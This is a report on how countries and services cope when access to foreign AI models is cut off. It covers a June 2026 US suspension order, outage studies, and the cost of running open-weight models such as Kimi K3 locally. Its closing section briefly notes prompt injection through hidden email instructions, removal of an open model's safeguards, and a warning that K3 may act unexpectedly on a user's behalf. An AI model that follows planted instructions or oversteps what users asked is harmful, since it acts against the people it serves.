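China has less leverage over foreigners who have already downloaded an open-weight model, because their copies would keep working. But without updates, those copies would gradually fall behind newer models, and the developer would not fix newly discovered flaws.

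On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. OpenRouter's customers want to switch models easily, so the figure overstates the Chinese share of AI use in general, but it is good evidence that such customers can move within months. Most of the rise must have come before the June order, so the order cannot explain it.

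### Was June a warning or an exception?

Supporters of the order can call it a safety measure. Lutnick demanded nothing of any foreign government. He required Anthropic to look for security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity, and the models returned when the company agreed. This is a fair reply to the claim that Washington used AI in June to coerce its allies, since coercing a government involves demanding something from it.

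A safety motive does little to reassure a foreign hospital, which loses the same service whether the motive is safety or pressure. Safety orders may even be more likely to recur than orders meant as pressure, because each new model will probably be better at finding software flaws. The 30 June letter allows the government to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

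Providers' need for foreign revenue protects foreign customers better from a provider's own decisions than from a government's. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep Fable 5 running and publicly disagreed with the order, but it obeyed the same evening. Its need for revenue gave it a reason to negotiate every day until the ban ended, which may be why the ban was short.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that coercion is self-defeating because it sends customers elsewhere. Their evidence includes Z.ai's release, an open model that the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a day later, and a Japanese model that its maker, Sakana, advertised as free of export-control risk. But models take months to train, so work on these must have begun before 12 June. The order may have affected when they were released and how they were advertised, but it didn't prompt their development. Government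 decisions to change suppliers would be better evidence, but they take longer to appear.

Allied officials responded cautiously. A European Commission spokesman said the Commission wanted more talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos but would not negotiate over its own laws, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). An executive at Cohere, a Canadian developer, said governments would use American systems where they could and "build around" the rest. Cohere would gain from such a shift. The German Marshall Fund found that trust between European and American cybersecurity specialists had survived because they had worked together for years.

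### The precedent of GPS and Galileo

The fear of losing access can create a competitor, as it did in satellite navigation. The United States military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. When President Clinton ended the practice, his government said it could still deny the signal in particular regions if national security required it.

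European governments did not want to depend on that choice. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to object to Galileo, a planned civilian satellite navigation system. European transport ministers approved its development the following March. Galileo began offering services in December 2016 and cost roughly €10 billion. The United States never cut Europe off from GPS, but the possibility was enough to justify the expense.

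Europe still uses GPS alongside Galileo, and most new phones use both, so each system can back up the other. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, phones and other receivers continued to use GPS.

After Britain decided to leave the European Union, it lost the prospect of full access to the encrypted government service of Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, although British companies had helped to build the system. Britain studied building its own satellite network but dropped the plan in 2020. A small country that joins a shared regional AI system could face the same problem if it later falls out with its partners.

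An AI provider can close a single customer's account, whereas the United States cannot refuse GPS to one customer because the civilian signal is broadcast to everyone. But a customer can switch AI models in days if another is good enough, which GPS users could not do while GPS was the only practical system. A navigation satellite works for a decade or more, while a frontier model is outdated within months. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. An AI equivalent of Galileo that took 15 years to build would be useless unless its owners kept paying for new models.

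### Promises and controls since July

Since the ban, the United States has widened access case by case but kept the power to end it. ENISA received Mythos 5 and OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, but as an agency that studies software flaws, it is a special customer. None of these arrangements obliges the United States to keep a hospital or a bank connected. A buyer can ask its supplier for notice and help with switching, but a private contract does not bind the American government.

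Britain lost some of its early access to new American AI models in September. The White House wanted American officials to review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*), and Anthropic then limited the institute's access to its new Mythos 5.1. By 12 October Washington had reversed itself and allowed early access again, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites The Telegraph. The dispute concerned safety testing, not everyday use, but it involved an ally whose institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch.

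A Commerce Department rule on the chips that run the models took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or in Macau. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives in the government's unit of processing power, works out at about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule avoids the legal puzzle of the June letter because it controls the physical export of chips and does not have to treat remote use as an export.

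The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies with American headquarters. A Thai hospital group would need a licence to buy such chips for its own models, while an American cloud company could install them in Bangkok without one, as long as the exporter reported it. The rule therefore makes it easier for these five countries to rent American-controlled inference than to run their own.

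In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), the department also promises to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and threatens them with possible consequences, including import restrictions and new licence requirements for chips. Unlike the June order, this threat ties a country's access to American technology directly to its government's conduct. The rule also formally removes an unenforced January 2025 control on model weights. Removing it does not rule out another letter like Lutnick's, since the June letter never relied on that control.

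## Natural experiments: what happened to work when AI stopped

The United States showed in June 2026 that a government can take a model away in an evening. How much work stops when that happens is a separate question, and the best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which an event outside the researchers' control takes AI away from one group of people but not from a similar group. Many of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences:

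effect = change among people who lost AI − change among people who kept it

If programmers' output falls by 10% in Italy and 4% in France in the same week, perhaps because of a holiday, the method attributes only the 6-point difference to the loss of AI. It assumes output in both countries would otherwise have changed by the same amount, so researchers check whether the two followed similar trends beforehand.

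### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy lost ChatGPT on 31 March 2023, after its data protection authority objected to how OpenAI collected personal data. Access returned on 28 April, after OpenAI met the authority's demands, according to *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024). Although the order came from their own government, Italian users were in the same position as customers cut off by a foreign government, because they lost one service while the rest of the internet still worked. ChatGPT was only four months old, so few people could have depended on it heavily.

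Programmers are easy to study because GitHub, a website where they store and share code, publicly records what they do and when. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) both used these records but reached different conclusions.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | More than 36,000 | 88,022 |
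| Italians compared with | Austria, France and Spain | France and Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Measure | Whether a user produced anything that day | Number of contributions each week |
| All users | No clear change | Down 6.4% |
| Least experienced users | Up about 10% for two working days | Down 15.2% |

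Kreitmeir and Raschky's margin of error runs from a 4% fall to a 9% rise in the overall figure. But Italians became about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported bug. Newer users did better without ChatGPT, perhaps because it was often wrong and beginners struggled to spot its errors.

The two results for all users could both be right if Italians worked on as many days but did less on each. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky found much the same result when they counted output instead of active days. The results for beginners conflict more directly, since one study found a gain and the other a loss. The studies define beginners differently (users who joined GitHub in 2017 or later versus the newest quarter of users), but that difference is unlikely to explain the conflict.

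The longer study is the better guide to a loss lasting weeks, because programmers write, test and review code in cycles too long to observe in four days. Bonabi and colleagues found that output was 8% below normal in the first week of the ban, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and 7% in the fourth. The margins of error are too wide to tell whether people were adapting. Overall output returned to normal once the ban ended, although beginners had not fully recovered four weeks later.

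*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), an earlier version of Kreitmeir and Raschky's paper, reported a more dramatic result. Among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the likelihood of publishing a software release fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. These users' total activity did not change, and the 2024 paper replaced this analysis, so the 50% drop is not a safe estimate of lost work.

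The ban also seems to have affected financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compares analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same Italian companies. Those in Italy used less AI, judging by software that detects machine-written text, and issued fewer earnings forecasts. An earlier working paper by the same team, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, reports that the gap between buying and selling prices widened for Italian shares, especially those that few analysts and institutions followed.

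Shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban, according to the investment company Mirova's summary of the working paper, published under the same title. Four weeks of lost work cannot explain a gap that large. If a company's shares cost 15 times its annual profit, losing a month's profit would justify a fall of only about 0.6%. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or stricter rules to come, or other news may have lowered the same companies' share prices.

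### Trading while ChatGPT was down

Provider outages make better experiments than a ban in one respect, because they come without warning and happen many times. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight major ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023. SMU, the Singapore university where the study began, reports that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% lower than average during the outages. The fall was larger for companies that had just published news and for those whose institutional owners trade often, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). That pattern is consistent with people using ChatGPT to interpret new information.

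Small investors reacted similarly. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* divided the trading day into five-minute intervals and found that their trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages and their number of trades by 6.3%. The result held after excluding days with company news or major economic announcements, and placebo tests showed no effect.

These studies are good evidence that some investors came to rely on ChatGPT within months of its release, but weak evidence of harm. Cheng and colleagues found that prices moved less during the outages, and an investor can usually trade an hour later at little cost. Postponing a hospital patient's treatment can do more harm.

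### How often AI providers fail

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a register of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI, cloud and software companies between January 2025 and October 2026. Of these, 709 lasted between one and 24 hours and affected developers' access to the models of 17 AI companies.

| Provider | Disruptions | Total hours | Average hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 303 | 838 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 175 | 887 | 5.1 |
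| Six other non-Chinese companies | 135 | 575 | 4.3 |
| Nine Chinese companies | 96 | 286 | 3.0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI each had a disruption in progress for up to about 5% of the period. A disruption may affect one model or only some requests, so this doesn't mean that all their customers were cut off for that long. The table also doesn't rank the companies by reliability, because a company that reports every small fault looks worse than one that doesn't report them. But provider failures are clearly the most common way of losing access, and they normally last hours.

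Of the disruptions with a known cause, 27% began at a cloud company or another supplier. New software or changed settings caused 20%, excess demand 19%, bugs 15% and network routing 14%. Companies gave no cause in 95% of their status reports, so these figures cover only the other 5%, which may not be typical.

### New programs stopped, but running programs did not

Wu used the register to study traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs profit from small price differences. Anyone can see when a trader publishes a new program and when an existing one trades, so the work of building software can be measured separately from the work that finished software does.

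On the day of an eight-hour disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI, the number of traders publishing a new program fell to 67% of normal. It was 82% the next day, 66% the day after, and 123% the day after that, as traders apparently finished delayed work. Over the four days, the number averaged about 15% below normal. The traders' non-trading contracts showed no such fall. Existing programs kept trading at 99% of their usual rate during outages.

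This is because a winning program responds in milliseconds, while a request to a cloud model takes seconds, so AI helps people write these programs but cannot easily take part in the trades. Similarly, a hospital appointment system that programmers built with AI would keep working through an outage, but an AI scribe would stop.

The main result rests on small numbers. Wu counted 2,892 new trading programs on Ethereum in 768 days, fewer than four a day, and the margin of error for the first day runs from 49% to 92% of normal. New contracts also fell on a second blockchain, Base, by 24% during OpenAI outages and by 27% when the coding assistant GitHub Copilot failed.

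Liquidations, in which a program sells a borrower's collateral after prices move, did not fit the pattern. They ran at between a fifth and a half of their normal rate during outages. The outages may not have caused the fall, since liquidations come in bursts that depend on the market and the fall did not reliably begin and end with the outages. But Wu does not explain it, and some live systems may have depended on AI.

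Wu tested only outages of up to 24 hours, so the study does not cover the 18-day suspension of June 2026. That suspension is also hard to study by comparing groups, because every customer lost Fable 5. Mythos 5 allows a better comparison, because some American organisations regained it before foreign ones, but few organisations had ever used it.

### Do people get worse at working without AI?

A study of colonoscopy casts doubt on the assumption in most outage plans that staff can go back to doing the work by hand. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021, and it switched on automatically on some days and off on others.

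Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after an AI system was introduced. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

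The tool ran on a processor in the clinic, so a broken cable would not have stopped it. The study is relevant here because it tested the same doctors on days when they had no AI, as they would have to work in an outage. If doctors get worse at working unaided, a clinic loses more in an outage than it gained by adopting AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. The loss when the system fails is probably smaller than the 14 points reached by adding the 6-point fall to that gain, because the doctors in those trials may already have been worse without AI, which would exaggerate its benefit.

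There are several other possible explanations for the Polish result:

- No comparison clinic went without AI, so a change of season or a general trend could have lowered detection.
- The later patients were younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and more of them were men. Adenomas are rarer in younger people but commoner in men. The fall remained after a statistical adjustment for age and sex.
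- Doctors were busier. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI.
- The Hospitalist reports that detection fell most in centres that had started with the highest rates. Budzyń's team concluded that even skilled doctors are vulnerable, but a centre with an unusually good three months would tend to fall back anyway.

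The harm to patients is also unclear. Doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and eight cancers, up from six, so the growths they missed may have been mostly small.

The main challenge comes from a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

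| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. But the Norwegian result does not rule out a decline like the one in the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%. Counting only polyps of 5 millimetres or more could also hide a decline in spotting tiny ones. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

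Budzyń and two colleagues have since described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. The doctors may instead have become less attentive, and Scientific American reports that Budzyń's team suspects a loss of motivation and focus. If so, they might recover within days of an outage, rather than the months it could take to rebuild a lost skill.

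van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter to the same journal, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". Doctors practise less of what the machine does well and turn to other tasks, much as people do with calculators. They think this becomes unsafe only when a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the machine is missing or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of performance with and without it. A hospital that kept such records would know how good its manual fallback was before it needed it.

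Other evidence is also mixed. Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace during outages, apparently because they had learned from it. Bonabi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had practised with a language model did worse in a later examination without it than people who had never used one. AI use may leave people better able to work without it if they used it to learn the job, and less able if they used it to avoid learning.

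### Why a short outage misleads

**People postpone work during an outage.** A programmer who loses a coding assistant at noon can write documentation until it returns. The Ethereum traders seem to have made up part of their lost work by the fourth day. A study that ended on the first evening would therefore overstate the damage from a short outage, and it would reveal little about a long one, in which people run out of other things to do.

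**People switch tools.** Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, which also ran on OpenAI's technology. To test whether they had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in languages that it did not. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. They took the similar declines as evidence that few people had switched. The difference is within the margin of error, but some switching would also make output fall less in the first group.

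**People evade the block.** Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump in Google searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and in the use of Tor, which hides a user's location. Bonabi and colleagues tried to exclude evasion by looking only at the first week, when they thought few people would have found a way round the ban, but the jump came within days, so that test is not convincing. People who kept using ChatGPT are counted as having lost it, which makes the measured effect too small.

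A broken cable would block most of these workarounds, because virtual private networks and other foreign models need the cable too. An organisation that must obey an export order also cannot ask its staff to disguise their location. The measured effects are therefore probably smaller than those of a national loss of access would be.

The averages also include people who never used the AI. If a quarter of the Italian programmers had been using ChatGPT, and only they were affected, the average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 26% among them. Far more people use AI at work now than in April 2023, so a similar ban today would probably lower the average by more, even if each user depended on AI no more than users did then.

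### What changes when the loss lasts weeks

A loss of several weeks could be less disruptive per day than short outages suggest. In the first hours people wait for the service to return, but once they know it will not, they reorganise. Managers can bring back paper forms, cancel less urgent work, move staff from other departments and find another model.

Backlogs work in the other direction. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a day and can process 1,050 with AI but only 800 by hand. The time it needs to catch up is

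days to catch up = days without AI × (claims received − claims processed by hand) ÷ (claims processed with AI − claims received)

After one day without AI, 200 claims are waiting, and the office clears them in four days. Some overtime might hide the problem completely. After 18 days, 3,600 claims are waiting, and the office needs 72 days to clear them. Spare capacity matters as much as the length of the outage. If the office could process 1,200 claims a day with AI, it would clear the same 3,600 claims in 18 days. An office that could handle all 1,000 daily claims by hand would have no backlog.

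Skills could improve or decline over several weeks without AI. Practice might restore neglected skills, and after a month doctors might search the screen as carefully as they used to. The longer Italian study suggests that beginners are the main concern. Employers that have hired mainly beginners since AI arrived have fewer people who can teach them the manual method.

All the people in these studies still had their jobs when AI stopped. Programmers could write code, analysts could read company accounts and doctors could examine patients, so the studies cover only the lower two degrees of dependence. If the benefits office had dismissed its caseworkers, it could not process any claims by hand, and an 18-day loss of AI would leave 18,000 claims waiting. Once AI returned, the office could process 1,050 claims a day, but 1,000 new ones would arrive each day, so clearing the backlog would take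 360 days.

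## Engineering tests: can a locally run model take over

A local fallback is a model and the computers to run it, kept inside the country and ready to take over. It could restore a service that no longer has the staff to work by hand, without waiting for a repair ship or a foreign government. Engineers have measured most of the parts of this switch, namely how capable downloadable models are, how fast they run and how long they take to start. Published tests of the whole switch, with real staff and real requests, are very hard to find.

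### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It takes an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, level with Claude Fable 5, the model that customers worldwide lost in June. A company that relied on Fable 5 can now download a rough equivalent that no provider can switch off.

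The gap does not close smoothly. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one headline index and found that the gap would reach zero on the date in the title. Dborin doubted this projection because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months for two years. It is now 3 December, and Raschka's index still shows a gap of three months.

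Government testers find longer gaps. In the spring, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about eight months behind. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged that newer Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2 nearly matched the best closed models in mathematics and science. In software engineering it scored 75% on a public test, where three closed models scored 81% to 90%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which involves rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, so the unpublished test is probably the better guide to unfamiliar work.

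Open-weight models trail most clearly in security. On 18 July, Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said that Kimi K3 had "all but erased" the American lead, citing its first place in a web design test. Five days later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that K3 trailed the leading American models on a simulated company network and did worse at turning known software flaws into working attacks. K3 did not manage the most serious kind of attack, running its own code on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest models succeeded in 20 on average. The results are preliminary and cover only security.

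K3 beat GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight leader in that field, and the gap with the frontier is narrowing. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. AISI warned that its latest result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the big jumps that closed models made in April 2026. K3.1 Pro came out in November, but a general index like Raschka's does not measure how much of the security gap it closed.

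Outside security, Moonshot's own figures suggest that K3 is close to the frontier. *Kimi K3*, the model's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, reports scores of 94.6 for K3 and 93.6 for Fable 5 on a set of legal tasks. Fable 5 leads by 56.3 to 54.4 on financial analysis and by 69.9 to 63.3 on questions about office documents. Developers choose which results to publish, and Moonshot ran K3 at its highest and slowest setting. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi thinks K3 probably does better on benchmarks than in practice and guesses that it is six months behind.

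Outside cybersecurity, a lag of three to eight months matters little to most essential services. A hospital that chose an AI scribe in 2025 was satisfied with a model that today's open-weight models surpass.

### Holding the weights and serving them

Anyone with enough disk space can store K3. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda, instead of the 2.8 terabytes they would need at one byte per parameter, because Moonshot publishes most of them at four bits each. Downloading them over a 100 Mbit/s connection would take about 35 hours, so a country should do it before a cable breaks.

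To serve the model, which means answering many people's requests at once, the operator has to load all the weights into the fast memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. NVIDIA lists its B200 chip with 180 gigabytes of memory and the newer B300 with 270. Eight B200s hold 1.44 terabytes, which is too little for K3, so an operator needs 16. Eight B300s hold 2.16 terabytes, which leaves about 600 gigabytes free. This free memory stores the working memory of every conversation in progress, and when it fills up, new requests have to wait.

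vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a widely used serving program, therefore says that K3 can "barely fit" on one eight-chip B300 server and that most real deployments use several. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more accelerators, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*.

Smaller models need much less hardware. Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from a Bulgarian supercomputing centre, describes running K3's predecessor on a single server. NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that four Intel workstation cards have enough memory for a model of 120 billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs on a good laptop. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, without a signal.

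| Model | Weights | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Crop-diagnosis model | Small | A phone |
| gpt-oss-20b | About 13 GB | A laptop with 16 GB of memory |
| gpt-oss-120b | About 65 GB | Four workstation cards with 128 GB in total |
| Kimi K2.6 | 594 GB | One server with eight H200s (1,128 GB) |
| Kimi K3 | 1,560 GB | One server with eight B300s, or two with eight B200s each; Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators |

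An eight-chip server of this class draws roughly 14 kilowatts, so 64 accelerators need about 110 kilowatts before cooling. Cruzes puts the limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, or one or two such servers. Denser racks need liquid cooling, which few hospital computer rooms have. Expanding a grid connection also takes much longer than installing computers. A laptop needs neither upgrade and keeps working for hours on its battery.

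Software and staff are the easiest requirements to overlook. *Hugging Face's Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, one user's report on running K3 on these older chips, describes one serving program that worked and another that failed because of a memory bug. Lambda found that two B200 servers lock up at their first exchange of data unless the operator turns off certain features. A specialist with internet access can fix either problem in a day or so, but after a cutoff the fix may be online and out of reach. National supercomputing centres often employ such a specialist, but few hospitals do.

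The licence also needs checking. Lambda describes K3's licence as a permissive custom one with a clause about offering the model as a service, so a ministry that runs K3 for its own staff may have different obligations from a telecoms company that sells access to hospitals.

### Ten million requests a day

The traffic estimate for a country of ten million people assumed ten million text requests a day. Models produce text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. If each answer takes 500 tokens, the average load is

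10,000,000 × 500 ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 58,000 tokens a second

People send most of their requests during working hours, so suppose peak demand is four times the average, or about 230,000 tokens a second. The number of accelerators needed is that figure divided by the tokens per second one accelerator can produce, and published measurements of that rate differ enormously.

For two older models, the best figures come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Lambda reports 53,463 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b on four of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, and NVIDIA lists 70,326 for DeepSeek-R1 on eight B300s. For K3, vLLM reports more than 2,000 tokens a second per chip at the fastest setting on a large GB300 rack. It is unclear whether this counts only the tokens in the answers (output) or also those in the questions (input), which are much quicker to process. If four-fifths of the tokens were input, as in Lambda's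 test of K3, output would be only about 400 tokens a second per chip. In that test, Lambda got 298 output tokens a second on 16 B200s, or about 19 per chip.

The table assumes $60,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server and network. This price is illustrative, and real quotes vary with order size and market conditions. The number of chips is rounded up to fill whole machines.

| Model and measurement | Output tokens per second per chip | Chips for all requests at peak | Chips for the most essential tenth |
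|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b on GB300s | 13,400 | 20 ($1.2 million) | 4 ($0.24 million) |
| DeepSeek-R1 on B300s | 8,800 | 32 ($1.9 million) | 8 ($0.5 million) |
| Kimi K3 on a GB300 rack, if all tokens are output | 2,000 | 120 ($7.2 million) | 16 ($1 million) |
| Kimi K3 on a GB300 rack, if a fifth are output | 400 | 584 ($35 million) | 64 ($3.8 million) |
| Kimi K3 in Lambda's test on B200s | 19 | 12,416 ($745 million) | 1,248 ($75 million) |

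The last row is far too pessimistic to use for planning, because Lambda sent K3 only 32 requests at a time and accelerators are efficient only when they process many requests together. The software was also new. But speed could still be a problem. Even at this light load, the first word took more than nine seconds to arrive on average, and one request in a hundred waited about 80 seconds or longer.

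The figures in the first two rows are too optimistic because chipmakers and cloud companies tune their MLPerf entries carefully and, according to The Decoder, choose the configurations that suit them. An ordinary operator might get half the listed performance.

The amount of calculation per token gives a rough check on the K3 estimates. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, about 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b's 5.1 billion. If speed fell in proportion, K3 would produce about 650 tokens a second on a GB300, which is between the two middle estimates. A reasonable budget for K3 is therefore $10 million to $35 million for all ten million requests, or $1 million to $4 million for the essential tenth. gpt-oss-120b costs far less but dates from August 2025, so a country that chose it would be using a model about 16 months old.

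Hidden reasoning could raise all these figures. K3 always reasons in text before it answers, and the operator can shorten this reasoning but not turn it off. If each request needed 2,000 tokens of reasoning as well as the 500-token answer, every chip count in the table would rise about fivefold, and the essential tenth on K3 would cost up to $18 million. But a relay that held routine requests until night would lower the peak, and a completely flat load would need only a quarter of the chips.

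A second site protects against fire or a power cut but doubles the cost. For the essential tenth, two sites would cost about half a million dollars with gpt-oss-120b and up to $7.7 million with K3. At the larger size, K3 would draw about a megawatt, not counting cooling.

Whether the chips sit idle also matters. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3 through its own API, so five billion output tokens a day would cost about $27 million a year, plus a charge for input. A $35 million cluster that handled those requests every day would save enough in API charges to cover its hardware in about 15 months, not counting electricity, buildings and staff. A cluster kept only for emergencies would save nothing in normal times, and its faults would go unnoticed until an emergency.

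### Cheaper inference, scarcer chips

Software improvements keep making the same hardware faster. On one type of GB300 rack, DeepSeek-R1's speed rose from 2,907 to 8,064 tokens a second per chip between two MLPerf rounds about seven months apart, according to Wccftech. Older chips are much slower. For the earlier round, NVIDIA reported 556 tokens a second for an H200, about a fifth of the GB300's speed, although the benchmark's organisers had not verified the H200 result. A government that plans to use its existing research computers should therefore test them with the chosen model and not rely on results from the newest chips.

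The choice of model affects the cost even more. At the developers' list prices, AISI estimated that long security tasks of the same size would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open-weight models. Closed models of similar ability cost about $85.

These savings may not reach a buyer in 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski describe material shortages of AI chips and their memory, and attribute them to the investment boom. The market researcher IDC estimates that supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's memory-chip capacity, Android Authority reported in December. A large model needs memory most of all, so the shortage affects K3 more than a model that fits on a laptop.

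Delivery time matters as much as price. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies can install NVIDIA's ready-made AI data centres in as little as 90 days, but that American export controls considerably delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer. Since November, some other countries have also needed an American licence for such chips. Either way, a government that orders hardware after losing access will not have it for the first months.

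Renting at home is quicker if a domestic data centre has spare chips. In July Hyperstack, a cloud company, deployed K3 on 32 older H100 chips, which rent for $64 an hour in total, or about $560,000 a year. A contract reserving such chips for hospitals in an emergency would cost money even in years when they weren't needed, but without a contract, other customers would take them first.

### What changes when a different model answers

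Connecting the new model is the simple part. K3 accepts requests in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, and Lambda shows how to point Anthropic's coding tool at a local copy by changing a few settings. A hospital's software could make the same change in minutes, but it might then fail in ways that a quick check would miss.

- **Missing context.** In a long conversation, K3 needs its own earlier reasoning back with each new message. Software written for another model may throw that reasoning away.
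- **Cut-off answers.** vLLM warns that a low test score for K3 more often comes from a truncated answer than a wrong one. A length limit that suits the old model may leave no room for K3's reasoning and its answer.
- **Shorter documents and no images.** K3 can read about a million tokens at once, but Lambda's set-up allows 49,152 and handles text only. A patient's full record might not fit, and a scanned letter would not work at all.
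- **Weaker prompts.** Companies adjust their instructions to one model over months. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without the wording that its developer recommends.

The most troublesome fault is an intermittent one. Models act on other software by producing structured commands, such as an instruction to file a clinical code. vLLM's engineers occasionally saw K3 write a command in a format that its own decoder did not recognise, so the system received an empty command. Other requests on the same set-up worked correctly. If this happened once in every 200 requests, a trial of 100 requests would have a 61% chance of missing it. A trial of about 600 requests would reduce that chance to 5%.

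A new model also needs a new safety case. Woodward and Rogoyski quote Moonshot, which warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous and advises users to set explicit limits. An agent that reads incoming email can follow instructions an attacker has hidden in a message. CAISI found that publicly known attacks of this kind never worked on GLM-5.2, but that repeated attempts with new ones succeeded sooner against it than against American closed models.

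The closed provider's filters and abuse monitoring disappear along with its service, so the local operator has to replace them. Anyone who controls the server can also remove the safeguards built into an open-weight model. But AISI points out that no provider can alter or retire a model that the user hosts. A hospital that tests one copy and leaves its settings alone can keep relying on the test results.

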